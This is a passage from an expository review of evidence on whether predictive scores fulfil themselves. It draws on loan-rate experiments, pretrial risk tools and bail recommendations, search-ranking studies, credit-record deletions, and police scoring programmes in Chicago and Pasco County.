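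The two experiments still give a reason to doubt that people generally behave as badly as their scores predict. In the game, a borrower who repaid less kept more money, and the bad prediction gave her an excuse. A student-loan borrower who pays late damages her record, and she can improve her score by paying on time. Whether people resist a bad forecast or give in to it may depend largely on which benefits them more, though neither experiment varied the incentives directly.

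### Loans at random interest rates

The self-fulfilling loan example depends on whether a higher interest rate makes the same person more likely to default. This is hard to determine from a bank's own records, partly because a high rate may put off safe borrowers and leave the bank with riskier ones, even if it makes no individual borrower more likely to default.

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) separated these possibilities by working with a South African company that made small loans to low-paid workers. Most of its customers normally paid 11.75% interest a month, and the typical loan was about $150, or a third of a month's pay. The company mailed about 58,000 offers with randomly chosen interest rates, almost all below its usual ones. The recipients were former clients with a good repayment history, according to the trial's registry entry (Karlan and Zinman, 2016).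 Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that the company then approved loans for 3,887 people.

After borrowers had accepted the rate in the letter, the company surprised some of them with a lower one. Suppose a group of borrowers accepts an offer at 10% a month, and some of them unexpectedly get their loans at 6%. All of them were willing to borrow at 10%, so if those who pay 10% default more often than those who pay 6%, the higher rate is the cause. To see what kind of borrower a high rate attracts, Karlan and Zinman compared people who had accepted different offers but paid the same rate.

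They found that a lower rate on the current loan didn't generally improve repayment, and found only weak evidence that high rates attracted riskier borrowers. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that higher rates reduced repayment overall, but that result may combine the effect of the rate itself with differences in who borrowed.

In another part of the experiment, after the loan terms were settled, the company told some borrowers, again chosen at random, that they could have the same low rate on future loans if they repaid this one on time. The result here was clearer. The promise didn't change what they owed, but it substantially improved repayment. This suggests that a bad score can also be self-fulfilling in a less obvious way, because a borrower who knows her score will keep her from getting cheap loans in future has less to lose by defaulting on an expensive one.

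A much larger trial in Mexico did find that the current interest rate affected default. Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, studied 144,000 people who held a credit card aimed at customers with little or no credit history. The bank randomly assigned each cardholder an annual rate of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. About 19% of cardholders defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points.

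Experts had expected a larger fall. Regulators at Mexico's central bank predicted 8.6 points on average, and researchers on a forecasting website predicted 5. Losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over the following eighteen months, about seven times the effect of the interest rate over the same period. Changing the rate had no effect on default among people who had held the card for less than a year, the customers a bank knows least about and is therefore most likely to misjudge.

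If the effect of interest rates on default is proportional, the Mexican result implies that raising a rate by seven points, such as from 7% to 14%, would raise default by about 0.6 percentage points. The earlier example of a self-fulfilling loan assumed a 3-point increase in default. Suppose a bank adds 1.5 points of interest for every extra point of forecast default. Based on the Mexican result, each extra point in the forecast would then cause roughly an eighth of a point of default. The forecasts would settle quickly as the bank retrained its model, and about an eighth of all defaults would come from the bank's own pricing, compared with half in the example where the lender settled at 10%.

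These calculations may not hold for other kinds of loan. Higher interest made the card debt grow but had little effect on the immediate payment, because the bank asked for a fixed share of the balance each month. With a loan repaid in equal instalments, the borrower pays the full increase from the first month. Castellanos and colleagues think such pressure on monthly budgets explains their results. They estimate that losing 1,000 pesos had similar effects on default whether the cause was higher interest, a higher minimum payment or unemployment.

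Aydın (2024), in *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*, found evidence that high monthly payments don't fully explain default. In a randomised trial of debt relief, borrowers fell behind least often when the lender cut their interest rate, even though other kinds of relief reduced their payments more. Some also defaulted because of payments that weren't due yet, whether or not they were short of cash. So an expensive loan may lead to default because the borrower can't pay, or because she decides it isn't worth continuing to pay. A bad score could fulfil itself either way, but a bank that only spread out the instalments would address only the borrower's inability to pay.

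All of these experiments assigned interest rates at random, and nobody's score changed. They are good tests of what happens after a bank uses a score to set an interest rate, but they don't test the effects of being refused credit, since everyone whose repayments the researchers followed had already received it.

### A pretrial score with and without the judge seeing it

American judges often have to decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone before trial, and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit another crime in the meantime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw this score. Court staff calculated it for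 everyone but showed it to the judge only when the case number was even.

Their early analysis covers about 1,890 people arrested in the first year of the trial:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise, without paying | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

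Showing the score made almost no difference to the judge's decisions, so it had little chance to affect what people did afterwards. The judge tended to be stricter with people who had higher scores, whether or not the score was shown. Someone looking only at the cases where it was shown could easily have concluded that the judge was following the score. The judge always had a police account of the arrest, and often heard from lawyers about the person's job, family or record.

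The score may have had larger effects within groups, making the judge more lenient with women, and stricter with men rated as risky. If so, these effects could partly cancel out in the average. But the groups were small, and Imai and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

The trial was also too small to rule out a modest overall effect. The margin of error on the difference in new criminal activity is about four percentage points either way. If showing the score changed one decision in twenty, and each changed decision raised the person's chance of another offence by ten points, the overall rate would rise by only half a point. That rise would almost certainly be too small for this trial to detect, although the ten-point increase would be serious for the people affected.

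The judge was free to ignore the score, so the experiment can't show what happens in courts where judges have less freedom to do so. Seeing some scores may also have changed how the judge assessed the other cases.

### Search rankings

When a search engine puts a page first, it is in effect predicting that the user wants that page. Users may then click on it because it suits them, or just because it is at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, separated these reasons with a browser extension that rearranged search results before users saw them. The 85 volunteers had agreed to take part in an experiment but didn't know which searches the extension was changing. Over five months, the researchers recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

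Google's first result got 43% of clicks when it stayed in first place and 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result. When the extension moved it to third place, it got less than half as many clicks as it did in first. The pages were the same, so the difference came from their positions.

Whichever result the extension put first usually got the most clicks. Judged only by clicks, several different rankings would therefore appear correct, like the rating agency's two correct forecasts for the same bank. But Google's ranking also partly reflected what users wanted, because its original first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

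These results put a lower limit on Google's performative power, its ability to change what people do by changing its algorithm. Moving the first result to third place reduced its share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google could change that share by at least that much among the volunteers. An earlier calculation in *Performative Power* (2022) used a study of search advertisements, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added about half a click per hundred displays. Because people rarely click on advertisements, this was an increase of 21%.

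Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the experiment with a 2017 European Commission case in mind. The Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in an eye-catching box. To imitate a mild version of this, the researchers compared pages with and without boxes and advertisements. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and the page also showed the box and any advertisements.

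They then estimated how much of a rival website's traffic Google could redirect. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site ranks in the top two, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's total traffic. The 80% is close to a figure in the Commission's decision, but the 70% is an assumption.

The researchers recruited the volunteers through personal contacts and email, so they may not be typical Google users. However, the Commission reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The effect seemed even larger on Bing, but that estimate is much less certain because the experiment included only about 600 Bing searches.

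### Comparing the routes

The ranking experiment has the largest and clearest effect, and that effect is self-fulfilling. People probably favour the top of other lists too, but the size of the effect will vary. An employer with a ranked list of job applicants may also start at the top, but has more reason to keep reading than someone looking for a train timetable.

The evidence on pricing also suggests self-fulfilment, but the effect is much smaller. The Mexican trial is a better guide than the South African one to what banks can expect, because it was far larger and its sample represented the bank's 1.3 million holders of that card. But its average effect doesn't apply to every cardholder, since the newest ones didn't respond to the interest rate at all.

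Experiments on people who learn their own scores are the hardest to generalise from. Bauer and Gill's game shows that a prediction can move behaviour closer to what was predicted, even when the prediction is wrong. But the same bad prediction had a large effect when it came from a model and almost none when it came from experts, although the investor knew about it in both cases. Because the source mattered that much within one game, the result is a poor guide to how a tenant, a pupil or a job applicant will react to a bad score.

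## Natural experiments in courts, lending, work and schools

Researchers can use a rule change in place of randomisation if it alters how an organisation treats some people but not similar others, because the unaffected people show roughly what would have happened to the rest without the change. They can also use a cut-off, for example by comparing borrowers just either side of the score at which a bank raises its interest rate. Researchers have used both methods to study decisions about jail, debt, work and school that nobody would make at random.

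### Kentucky's bail recommendations

When police arrested someone in Kentucky in 2011, a court officer interviewed the defendant and phoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether to demand money for release. The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level, but the judge did not hear the score behind it. That score came from twelve yes-or-no questions and estimated the risk of another arrest or a missed court date. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the form, which added seven points for a pending case and two points each for a past failure to appear in court, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk, while one who also had no verified means of support scored 14, which counted as high risk.

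In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change how officers calculated the scores. This allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, which most organisations introduce together.

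About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but judges had been granting "lenient bail", Albright's term for release without a money requirement, in only about a third of cases. A recommendation of lenient bail that matched this practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature, which wanted to spend less on jails, applied it to all scores below 14. Either cut-off could have been used with the same scores, so the choice was a matter of policy.

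Albright's first design compares how bail decisions changed at different risk levels. After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Anything else that made judges more lenient that summer, such as overcrowded jails, should have helped the high-risk group too.

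The other design looks only at people near the cut-off. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those who scored 14. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for a 13 and "high" for a 14, and people who scored 14 more often had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that leaves 6.2 points for the effect of the recommendation. That is an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of people scoring 14 who got lenient bail.

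Before June 2011, officers could leave out the risk level. The law then required them to mention it, so some judges may have started using the predictions at the same time as the recommendations, which complicates the analysis. To estimate how many did, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

| Scores compared | What differs | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law |
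|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 and 6 | The label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the lower boundary, the gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, a 30 to 40% rise in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

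Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that such people are low risk, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study covers about 131,000 cases, but fewer than three months of them come from before the law, so the estimates of the gaps before it are imprecise. The law, which was about 150 pages long, also made other changes. Albright left out offences for which it called for citations instead of arrests, but any other provision that affected lower-risk defendants more could still distort the results.

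Even so, this is unusually direct evidence that a decision rule can direct decisions independently of the score, because the decisions changed while the scores stayed the same. The labels mattered too, since a defendant who scored 5 did noticeably better than one who scored 6. But a judge who hears only "moderate" can't tell a 6 from a 13, so that gap may reflect missing information rather than any sense of being told what to do.

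### Cover for a judge's mistakes

Albright argues that the Kentucky recommendation influenced judges by reducing the blame they would face for releasing someone. If that person commits a crime, the judge's mistake is public, but nobody can know whether someone kept in jail would have behaved well. When the recommendation is to release, some of the blame for a bad outcome goes to the legislature. Fear of a penalty is unlikely to explain the effect, because judges could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

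Suppose that money bail always leads to detention, and that a judge minds being blamed for one bad release ten times as much as detaining one person. That judge will release people whose risk of misconduct is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the judge will release people with a risk of up to 20%. Like the bank whose losses on a failed loan fell, the judge has moved the cut-off without changing the estimate of anyone's risk.

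The Kentucky data rule out the idea that recommendations work only by giving judges better predictions, but they don't show that blame is the reason. Some judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it was entitled to set bail policy, which would be much closer to obedience in Véliz's sense. Others may just have found it easier to agree than to give a reason.

Elections offer some evidence that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that bail judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Respect for the tool wouldn't explain that timing. However, judges who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk people before an election even without a recommendation.

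Relying on a score can also be risky for a judge. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge who expects the public to distrust the tool gets little protection from using it.

Two other cases that Albright cites suggest that Kentucky isn't unique. David Hausman found that US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their software stopped recommending release, though its risk predictions changed at the same time. In an older study of sentencing guidelines, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl found that when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges' sentences shifted towards the wrong figure. Those recommendations came from a printed worksheet, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in algorithms.

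### Judges who overrule the tool

A recommendation can have a large effect even when judges reject it most of the time. If lenient bail in Kentucky rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, judges still demanded money from more than half of the people for whom the law recommended lenient bail. Megan Stevenson was the first to study the law's effects. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the tools had done little to reduce incarceration, partly because judges used them so differently.

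Albright measured a different outcome, so this doesn't contradict Albright's result. A defendant who can afford bail goes home whether or not the judge demands money, so a big increase in lenient bail may free far fewer people than it seems to. Lenient bail matters most to people with no savings. McKay describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

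*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how often judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations to release or detain defendants, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw a one-page report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. But the release rate still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool began to recommend detention. If the recommendations had been binding, the rate would have fallen from 100% to zero.

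The scores influenced the judges, but the judges had much more freedom than the loan officer whose screen shows "decline". To test whether this freedom helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical policy of releasing the same share of defendants in order of their scores. About 90% of the judges did worse than this policy. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random.

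That comparison requires knowing how people in jail would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the chance assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with low scores, and the conduct of those defendants indicates how similar people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. Angelova and colleagues attribute this to better prediction, noting that these judges focused more on mental health, drug use and money. But the same judges were much more likely to order drug treatment or counselling as a condition of release. If the treatment worked, part of what looks like skill at prediction was the judges improving their defendants' behaviour, which the tool can't do by ranking people more accurately.

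### Detention and later offending

A pretrial score predicts what a defendant will do before trial, but jail largely prevents the defendant from doing it. A high score is therefore self-negating for someone who stays in jail, and nobody can check whether it was right. A Kentucky reform allows a rough check across many such people. Between 2013 and 2017 the state automatically released many people charged with minor, nonviolent offences, which raised the release rate from 76.6% to 90.3%. Missed court dates rose from 10.7% to 14%, but new arrests before trial didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, according to *Pretrial Detention* (2024), a review by APPR, an American organisation that promotes fairer pretrial practices.

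Recidivism scores may produce crime if the detention they lead to makes people more likely to reoffend later. Comparing detained defendants with released ones would be misleading, because judges tend to detain people they already consider dangerous, so researchers have used the rotas that assign cases to judges. Suppose a rota randomly assigns defendants to two judges. The strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and the lenient one 40, and 31 of the strict judge's defendants later reoffend, compared with 30 of the lenient judge's. The ten extra detentions therefore produced one extra reoffender, which means detention raised the risk of reoffending by about 10 percentage points for people whose freedom depended on which judge they got. This calculation assumes that the judges differ only in how many people they detain, which is doubtful if one of them also orders more drug treatment.

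The most worrying results in APPR's review come from misdemeanour cases in Houston. Detention reduced new arrests there for only the first 30 days. After eighteen months, detained defendants had 22.7% more new misdemeanour charges and 30.9% more new felony charges than those released.

Other places show smaller effects or none. In New York, Philadelphia and Miami, detention lowered arrests before trial and raised them afterwards by about the same amount, which would leave the total almost unchanged, though APPR takes this as evidence that detention harms public safety in the long run. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) used randomly assigned judges and found that detention reduced crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. A Danish study in APPR's review found only small and statistically insignificant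 differences in reoffending.

In *Locked up and awaiting trial*, DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque (2025) report a larger effect across three jail systems in two American states. They estimate that a week or more in detention raised the odds of a missed court date or an arrest by roughly 50%, which would raise a 30% chance to about 39%. But they compared changes over time instead of relying on randomly assigned judges, so they had to use statistical adjustment to rule out other differences between detained and released people.

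Most natural experiments on prison sentences after conviction find little effect on reoffending. A few find that prison reduces it, mainly where prisons emphasize rehabilitation, and a few find an increase, mainly where they don't. The effect in the earlier example, where prison doubled reoffending from 20% to 40%, is therefore much larger than most of this research supports. On present evidence, a self-fulfilling loop is more plausible for pretrial detention than for prison sentences, though its size seems to vary a lot from place to place.

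A score that leads to detention can also raise the person's next score, even if detention doesn't change their behaviour. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention makes conviction significantly more likely, mostly because more people plead guilty. Someone in jail on a minor charge may be able to go home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for a trial. In Kentucky, a first misdemeanour conviction then added two points to the person's score at the next arrest. Someone who would have scored 12 scored 14 instead and lost the recommendation for lenient bail. The conviction counted as evidence about the defendant, although it might have come partly from an earlier judge's decision to keep him in jail.

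As in Dane County, even a harmful effect could be hard to notice. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a recommendation to detain reduced release by 14 percentage points. With a reduction of that size, if detention raised later offending by 10 percentage points, the recommendation would lead 14 more of every 1,000 people just over the cut-off to offend. A court could easily attribute that increase to an unusual year.

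### Erased debts and bankruptcies

Credit bureaus have to delete old defaults and bankruptcies after a set number of years. A person's record then improves overnight without any change in the person, so researchers can measure the effect of the bad mark itself. Researchers used the randomised loan offers to measure how interest rates affect repayment. They can use deletions to test whether a bad record also causes harm outside lending, particularly in the job market, since some employers check applicants' credit reports.

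Two careful studies disagree about how credit records affect employment. Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, used a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus kept past defaults on file. They estimated that, for people at the margins of the labour and credit markets, an extra year with a default on file cut employment by about 3 percentage points and annual earnings by about $1,000. The loss of credit was only about a quarter as large as the loss of earnings.

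*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Will Dobbie, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared people in the United States who had gone through one of two forms of bankruptcy. Credit reports show Chapter 13 bankruptcies for seven years and Chapter 7 bankruptcies for ten. When the Chapter 13 mark disappeared, people's credit scores jumped and they took on more credit card and mortgage debt. Their employment and earnings didn't change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

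Goldsmith-Pinkham's team suggests that a lender relies mainly on the credit report, whereas an employer also has interviews, references and a work history. That explains the American result but not the Swedish one. Differences between the two groups of borrowers may explain why the results diverged. Chapter 13 requires a regular income to fund a repayment plan, so many of the Americans probably had steady jobs and weren't looking for work when the mark came off. The Swedish borrowers were less established in the labour market, so more of them would have been looking for work and one bad signal could do more damage. The marks also differed in age, and a seven-year-old bankruptcy is weaker evidence about an applicant than a recent default.

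Neither result establishes that bad credit records cause default. They might do so by putting people out of work. In the Mexican credit card trial, losing a job made borrowers 7.6 percentage points more likely to default. If an extra year with a bad record put 3 in 100 people out of work, as in Sweden, and job loss had the same effect on them, the default rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it combines two countries and two kinds of borrower, but it suggests that bad records cause little default through unemployment.

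A bad record might also make its own prediction less likely to come true, by keeping someone out of debt. The Americans borrowed more after their records improved, and people with more debt have more to default on. The net effect could go either way, but a borrower who loses a job because of an old default is harmed whether or not she defaults again.

### Cashiers and biased managers

In workplaces, the best evidence that predictions fulfil themselves concerns human expectations rather than scores. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente studied cashiers in a French supermarket chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, and their schedules were almost unrelated to who those managers were. The researchers measured the managers' bias with an Implicit Association Test, which times how readily people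 link a group with good or bad qualities.

Ethnic minority cashiers did worse on days with a biased manager. They were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers showed no such pattern. Because the same people worked under both sorts of manager, differences in ability between cashiers can't explain the result.

The managers apparently had less to do with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. Open hostility doesn't seem to have been the cause. A manager's infrequent contact was enough to affect the cashiers, whereas Bauer and Gill's borrowers had to read a prediction about themselves before it could affect them.

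This did not show in the company's averages. Over all shifts, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, but minority cashiers did significantly better than the others under unbiased managers. Suppose minority cashiers scan 22 items a minute under an unbiased manager and 18 under a biased one, while everyone else scans 20. If half of the shifts have biased managers, both groups average 20, and the company sees no problem. Glover and colleagues think the chain was holding minority applicants to a higher standard, in effect making them compensate in advance for how some managers would treat them.

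The study is strong evidence that a manager's attitude can produce the poor performance that would seem to justify it. It's weaker evidence about the effect of performance scores, because an Implicit Association Test doesn't measure what a manager expects of a particular cashier, and a manager who sees a low score might respond by offering more training. An employer could test the effect of scores by showing them to some managers and not to others.

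### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Accurate predictions can also make little difference. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that estimates each student's risk of not graduating, so that staff can step in. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues examined nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out.

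To see whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. The more serious warning may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data are also compatible with no improvement.

Early-warning scores are meant to prompt help that makes their predictions less likely to come true. In Wisconsin, the predictions stayed accurate and graduation rates barely changed, if at all, so the forecasts may have had little effect on outcomes. This is disappointing, but there is also no sign that the labels did harm overall, for instance by leading teachers to give up on students marked as high risk.

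The comparison measures what happens when a student moves from one category to the next, so it would miss any benefit that reached students on both sides of the cut-off. If the system prompted a school to hire a counsellor for everybody, for example, the comparison would not detect the benefit.

Perdomo and Britton's team also argues that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual predictions, by looking only at students' schools and districts. If 40 of every 100 students drop out at one school and 5 of every 100 at another, a programme for everyone at the first school would reach most of the students in trouble without telling any fourteen-year-old that she is likely to fail. They say this holds even when individual predictions are accurate and good interventions exist, because so much of the risk comes from where a student goes to school. But a principal with one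 tutor and 300 students still has to choose whom to help, and knowing that the whole school is at risk won't help her choose.

### Links that nobody has tested well

There seems to be no good study of whether raising people's insurance premiums because of their health makes their health worse. It could happen in steps. An insurer charges a man more because of his heart condition, and he drops the policy, skips check-ups to save money, and has the heart attack that the insurer's score predicted. Research on having or lacking insurance is relevant to the later steps, but it doesn't show how many people drop their cover because a score raised the price.

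A cut-off in an insurer's pricing could provide the comparison, but researchers would need medical records from outside the company, because the insurer's own data end when a customer leaves. They would also find few such cut-offs in the United States, where federal law has barred health insurers since 2014 from charging individual customers more for being ill.

The evidence on hiring has a similar gap. The credit studies show what can happen when an old debt stays on a person's record, but not whether rejection by a hiring score makes someone less employable. A rejection could, for example, lengthen a spell out of work that the next employer's software then counts against the applicant.

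Even in the courts, the evidence for each step comes from separate studies. Albright measured how recommendations change bail decisions, while the detention studies measured how jail changes later offending, in different cities and with different defendants. The defendants a recommendation keeps out of jail may not be those jail would have harmed most. A study that followed defendants on both sides of Kentucky's cut-off for several years after their cases ended could test the full sequence from recommendation to later offending.

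## Case records from policing, health insurance and hiring

Official reports, court filings and investigative journalism can show how a score moved through an organisation, from the analysts who calculated it to the staff who acted on it. They are often the best evidence of how organisations use scores, but much weaker evidence of what the scores caused, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same people without the scores. They do sometimes show whether staff responded to a mismatch between forecast and facts by revising the forecast or by putting pressure on the people it described.

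### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began scoring people for their risk of involvement in gun violence, using a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The version they tried in 2013 relied on records of people arrested together. A man's score rose if police had once arrested him with someone who was later murdered, or with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The score estimated his own risk of being murdered, so it was meant to identify likely victims.

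Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Headquarters listed 426 people whom the model had picked out as likely murder victims, and left the commanders of 22 police districts to decide what to do about them. Most commanders told officers to contact the people listed, either by visiting their homes or by approaching them if they happened to see them. The list didn't come up in about two thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. When senior officers did give advice, it included finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offences.

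The department refused to choose names at random, so the researchers compared listed people with others who had similar scores and police records but weren't on the list. The results for the following year were as follows:

| Outcome | Likelihood relative to similar people not listed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | No |
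| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any of these gun-violence outcomes | 1.18 | No |
| Police recorded a contact with them | 1.48 | Yes |

The list didn't protect people from being shot and, as far as anyone can tell, didn't make it more likely, so it wasn't a self-fulfilling prediction of murder. But listed people were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, an outcome the model wasn't designed to predict.

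Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects. That fits the finding that extra contact with officers explained hardly any of the rise in arrests. Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped to solve crimes, which it did if the suspects were guilty. But detectives may have missed shooters who weren't on the list if they looked there first and stopped, and the arrest figures would look the same in either case.

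The finding also rests on very few people. Police arrested nine listed people for shootings, against five in the matched group. The researchers tested five measures of gun violence, and chance alone would produce a result this strong on at least one of them about one time in fifteen. Even after matching, the listed people had higher risk scores, which the researchers had to adjust for. Records gave the date of the shooting for only five of the nine arrests. One of those five shootings happened before the list existed, so the list can't have provoked it, though it may have led to the arrest.

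Later versions predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within eighteen months. This made it easier for a forecast to fulfil itself. If detectives picked a suspect because he was on the list, his arrest could make the forecast look correct. It would also raise his next score, because arrests for violence were among the model's inputs. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) criticised the model for treating an arrest as proof of a crime, even if a court later acquitted the person. Nobody has measured how often such arrests raised scores.

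The loop couldn't have run for much of the programme's life, because nobody was updating the scores. The inspector general found that they stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2019. People who kept out of trouble during that time kept their old scores, and anyone first arrested in 2017 had no score. By July 2018 the department held scores for 399,412 people, including everyone it had arrested in the four years before the last calculation. It didn't score people who had been shot but never arrested.

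Officers kept writing these out-of-date scores into arrest reports, and district commanders could use them to help select people for a programme of tougher prosecution. A high score could also lead to a warning visit, after which the person might face harsher charges if police arrested him again. One district commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, although police had confirmed only 16% as members. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access to the scores, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received some.

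Police in Chicago let the forecast become outdated and kept acting on it. They did not correct it or consistently try to make it come true. By the time RAND published its evaluation of the first version, the department was using the fifth, and nobody had evaluated the versions in between. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

A separate trial in Chicago had the comparison group that the list lacked. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, describes how an algorithm and human recruiters identified 2,456 men at high risk, and the researchers chose at random which of them to offer a job and therapy. Over 20 months, there were 11 shooting and murder victimisations for every 100 men in the control group. The programme offered these men nothing, so that figure is a fairly clean test of whether the predictions of danger were right. The Chicago police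 couldn't run such a test on their own list because they had told officers to act on every name.

### Pasco County's "prolific offenders"

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used scores to decide which people were likely to keep committing crimes, mostly burglary and theft. *Targeted*, a 2020 Tampa Bay Times investigation, explains that people got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. They could get more for appearing in five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names from these scores, and analysts picked about 100 by hand. The office described them in its manual as people who were "not likely to reform".

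The score was a points total rather than a probability of reoffending, so nobody could check its calibration. From September 2015 to 2020, the office used the score in listing 946 people, at least a tenth of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 visits to check on them.

Some visits were friendly, and three of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed didn't object to them. Other visits involved several patrol cars, late-night knocking and fines for long grass or missing house numbers. A former corporal, who was suing the office over his departure, said deputies measured the grass if a family wouldn't cooperate. When people didn't pay the fines, he said, courts issued warrants and deputies arrested them.

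This is one way a forecast of crime could produce an arrest without any change in the person's conduct, and the arrest would then add points to the person's score. In the best-documented cases, however, the punishment fell on parents. Deputies arrested one boy's father three times, once for missing a hearing about a citation he said he had never received. The office had forecast that another boy would commit crimes, and his mother spent 76 days in jail after a confrontation at her door during one of its visits. She pleaded guilty to get home for Christmas, which left her with a criminal record, and she told the newspaper that she hadn't been able to find work since.

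Deputies sometimes kept checking on people after acknowledging that a forecast seemed wrong. They visited one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about five months. More than once they accepted that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep checking because he was a target. A deputy told another teenager's mother that her son was still labelled a prolific offender, "which means he's going to keep getting checked on".

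Here the label worked as an order to the deputies rather than to the people it described. Former staff told the newspaper that supervisors asked after every shift how many checks each squad had made, and that deputies who made too few could lose desirable assignments. The sheriff's managers applied this pressure, and they could have done the same with a list drawn up without any score.

The office eventually removed some names. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) records that the office stopped listing one of the people in the case after 2016 and another in 2019. But internal documents suggest that at least some deputies cared more about getting rid of the people on the list than about correcting it. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that sued the sheriff, quotes a deputy's email saying the aim was to make people "move away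 or go to prison". A colleague boasted in his performance review of helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses.

Either result would have hidden a mistaken forecast. A teenager who moved to the next county would disappear from Pasco's crime figures whether or not they had stopped stealing, and the sheriff's office could count both cases as successes.

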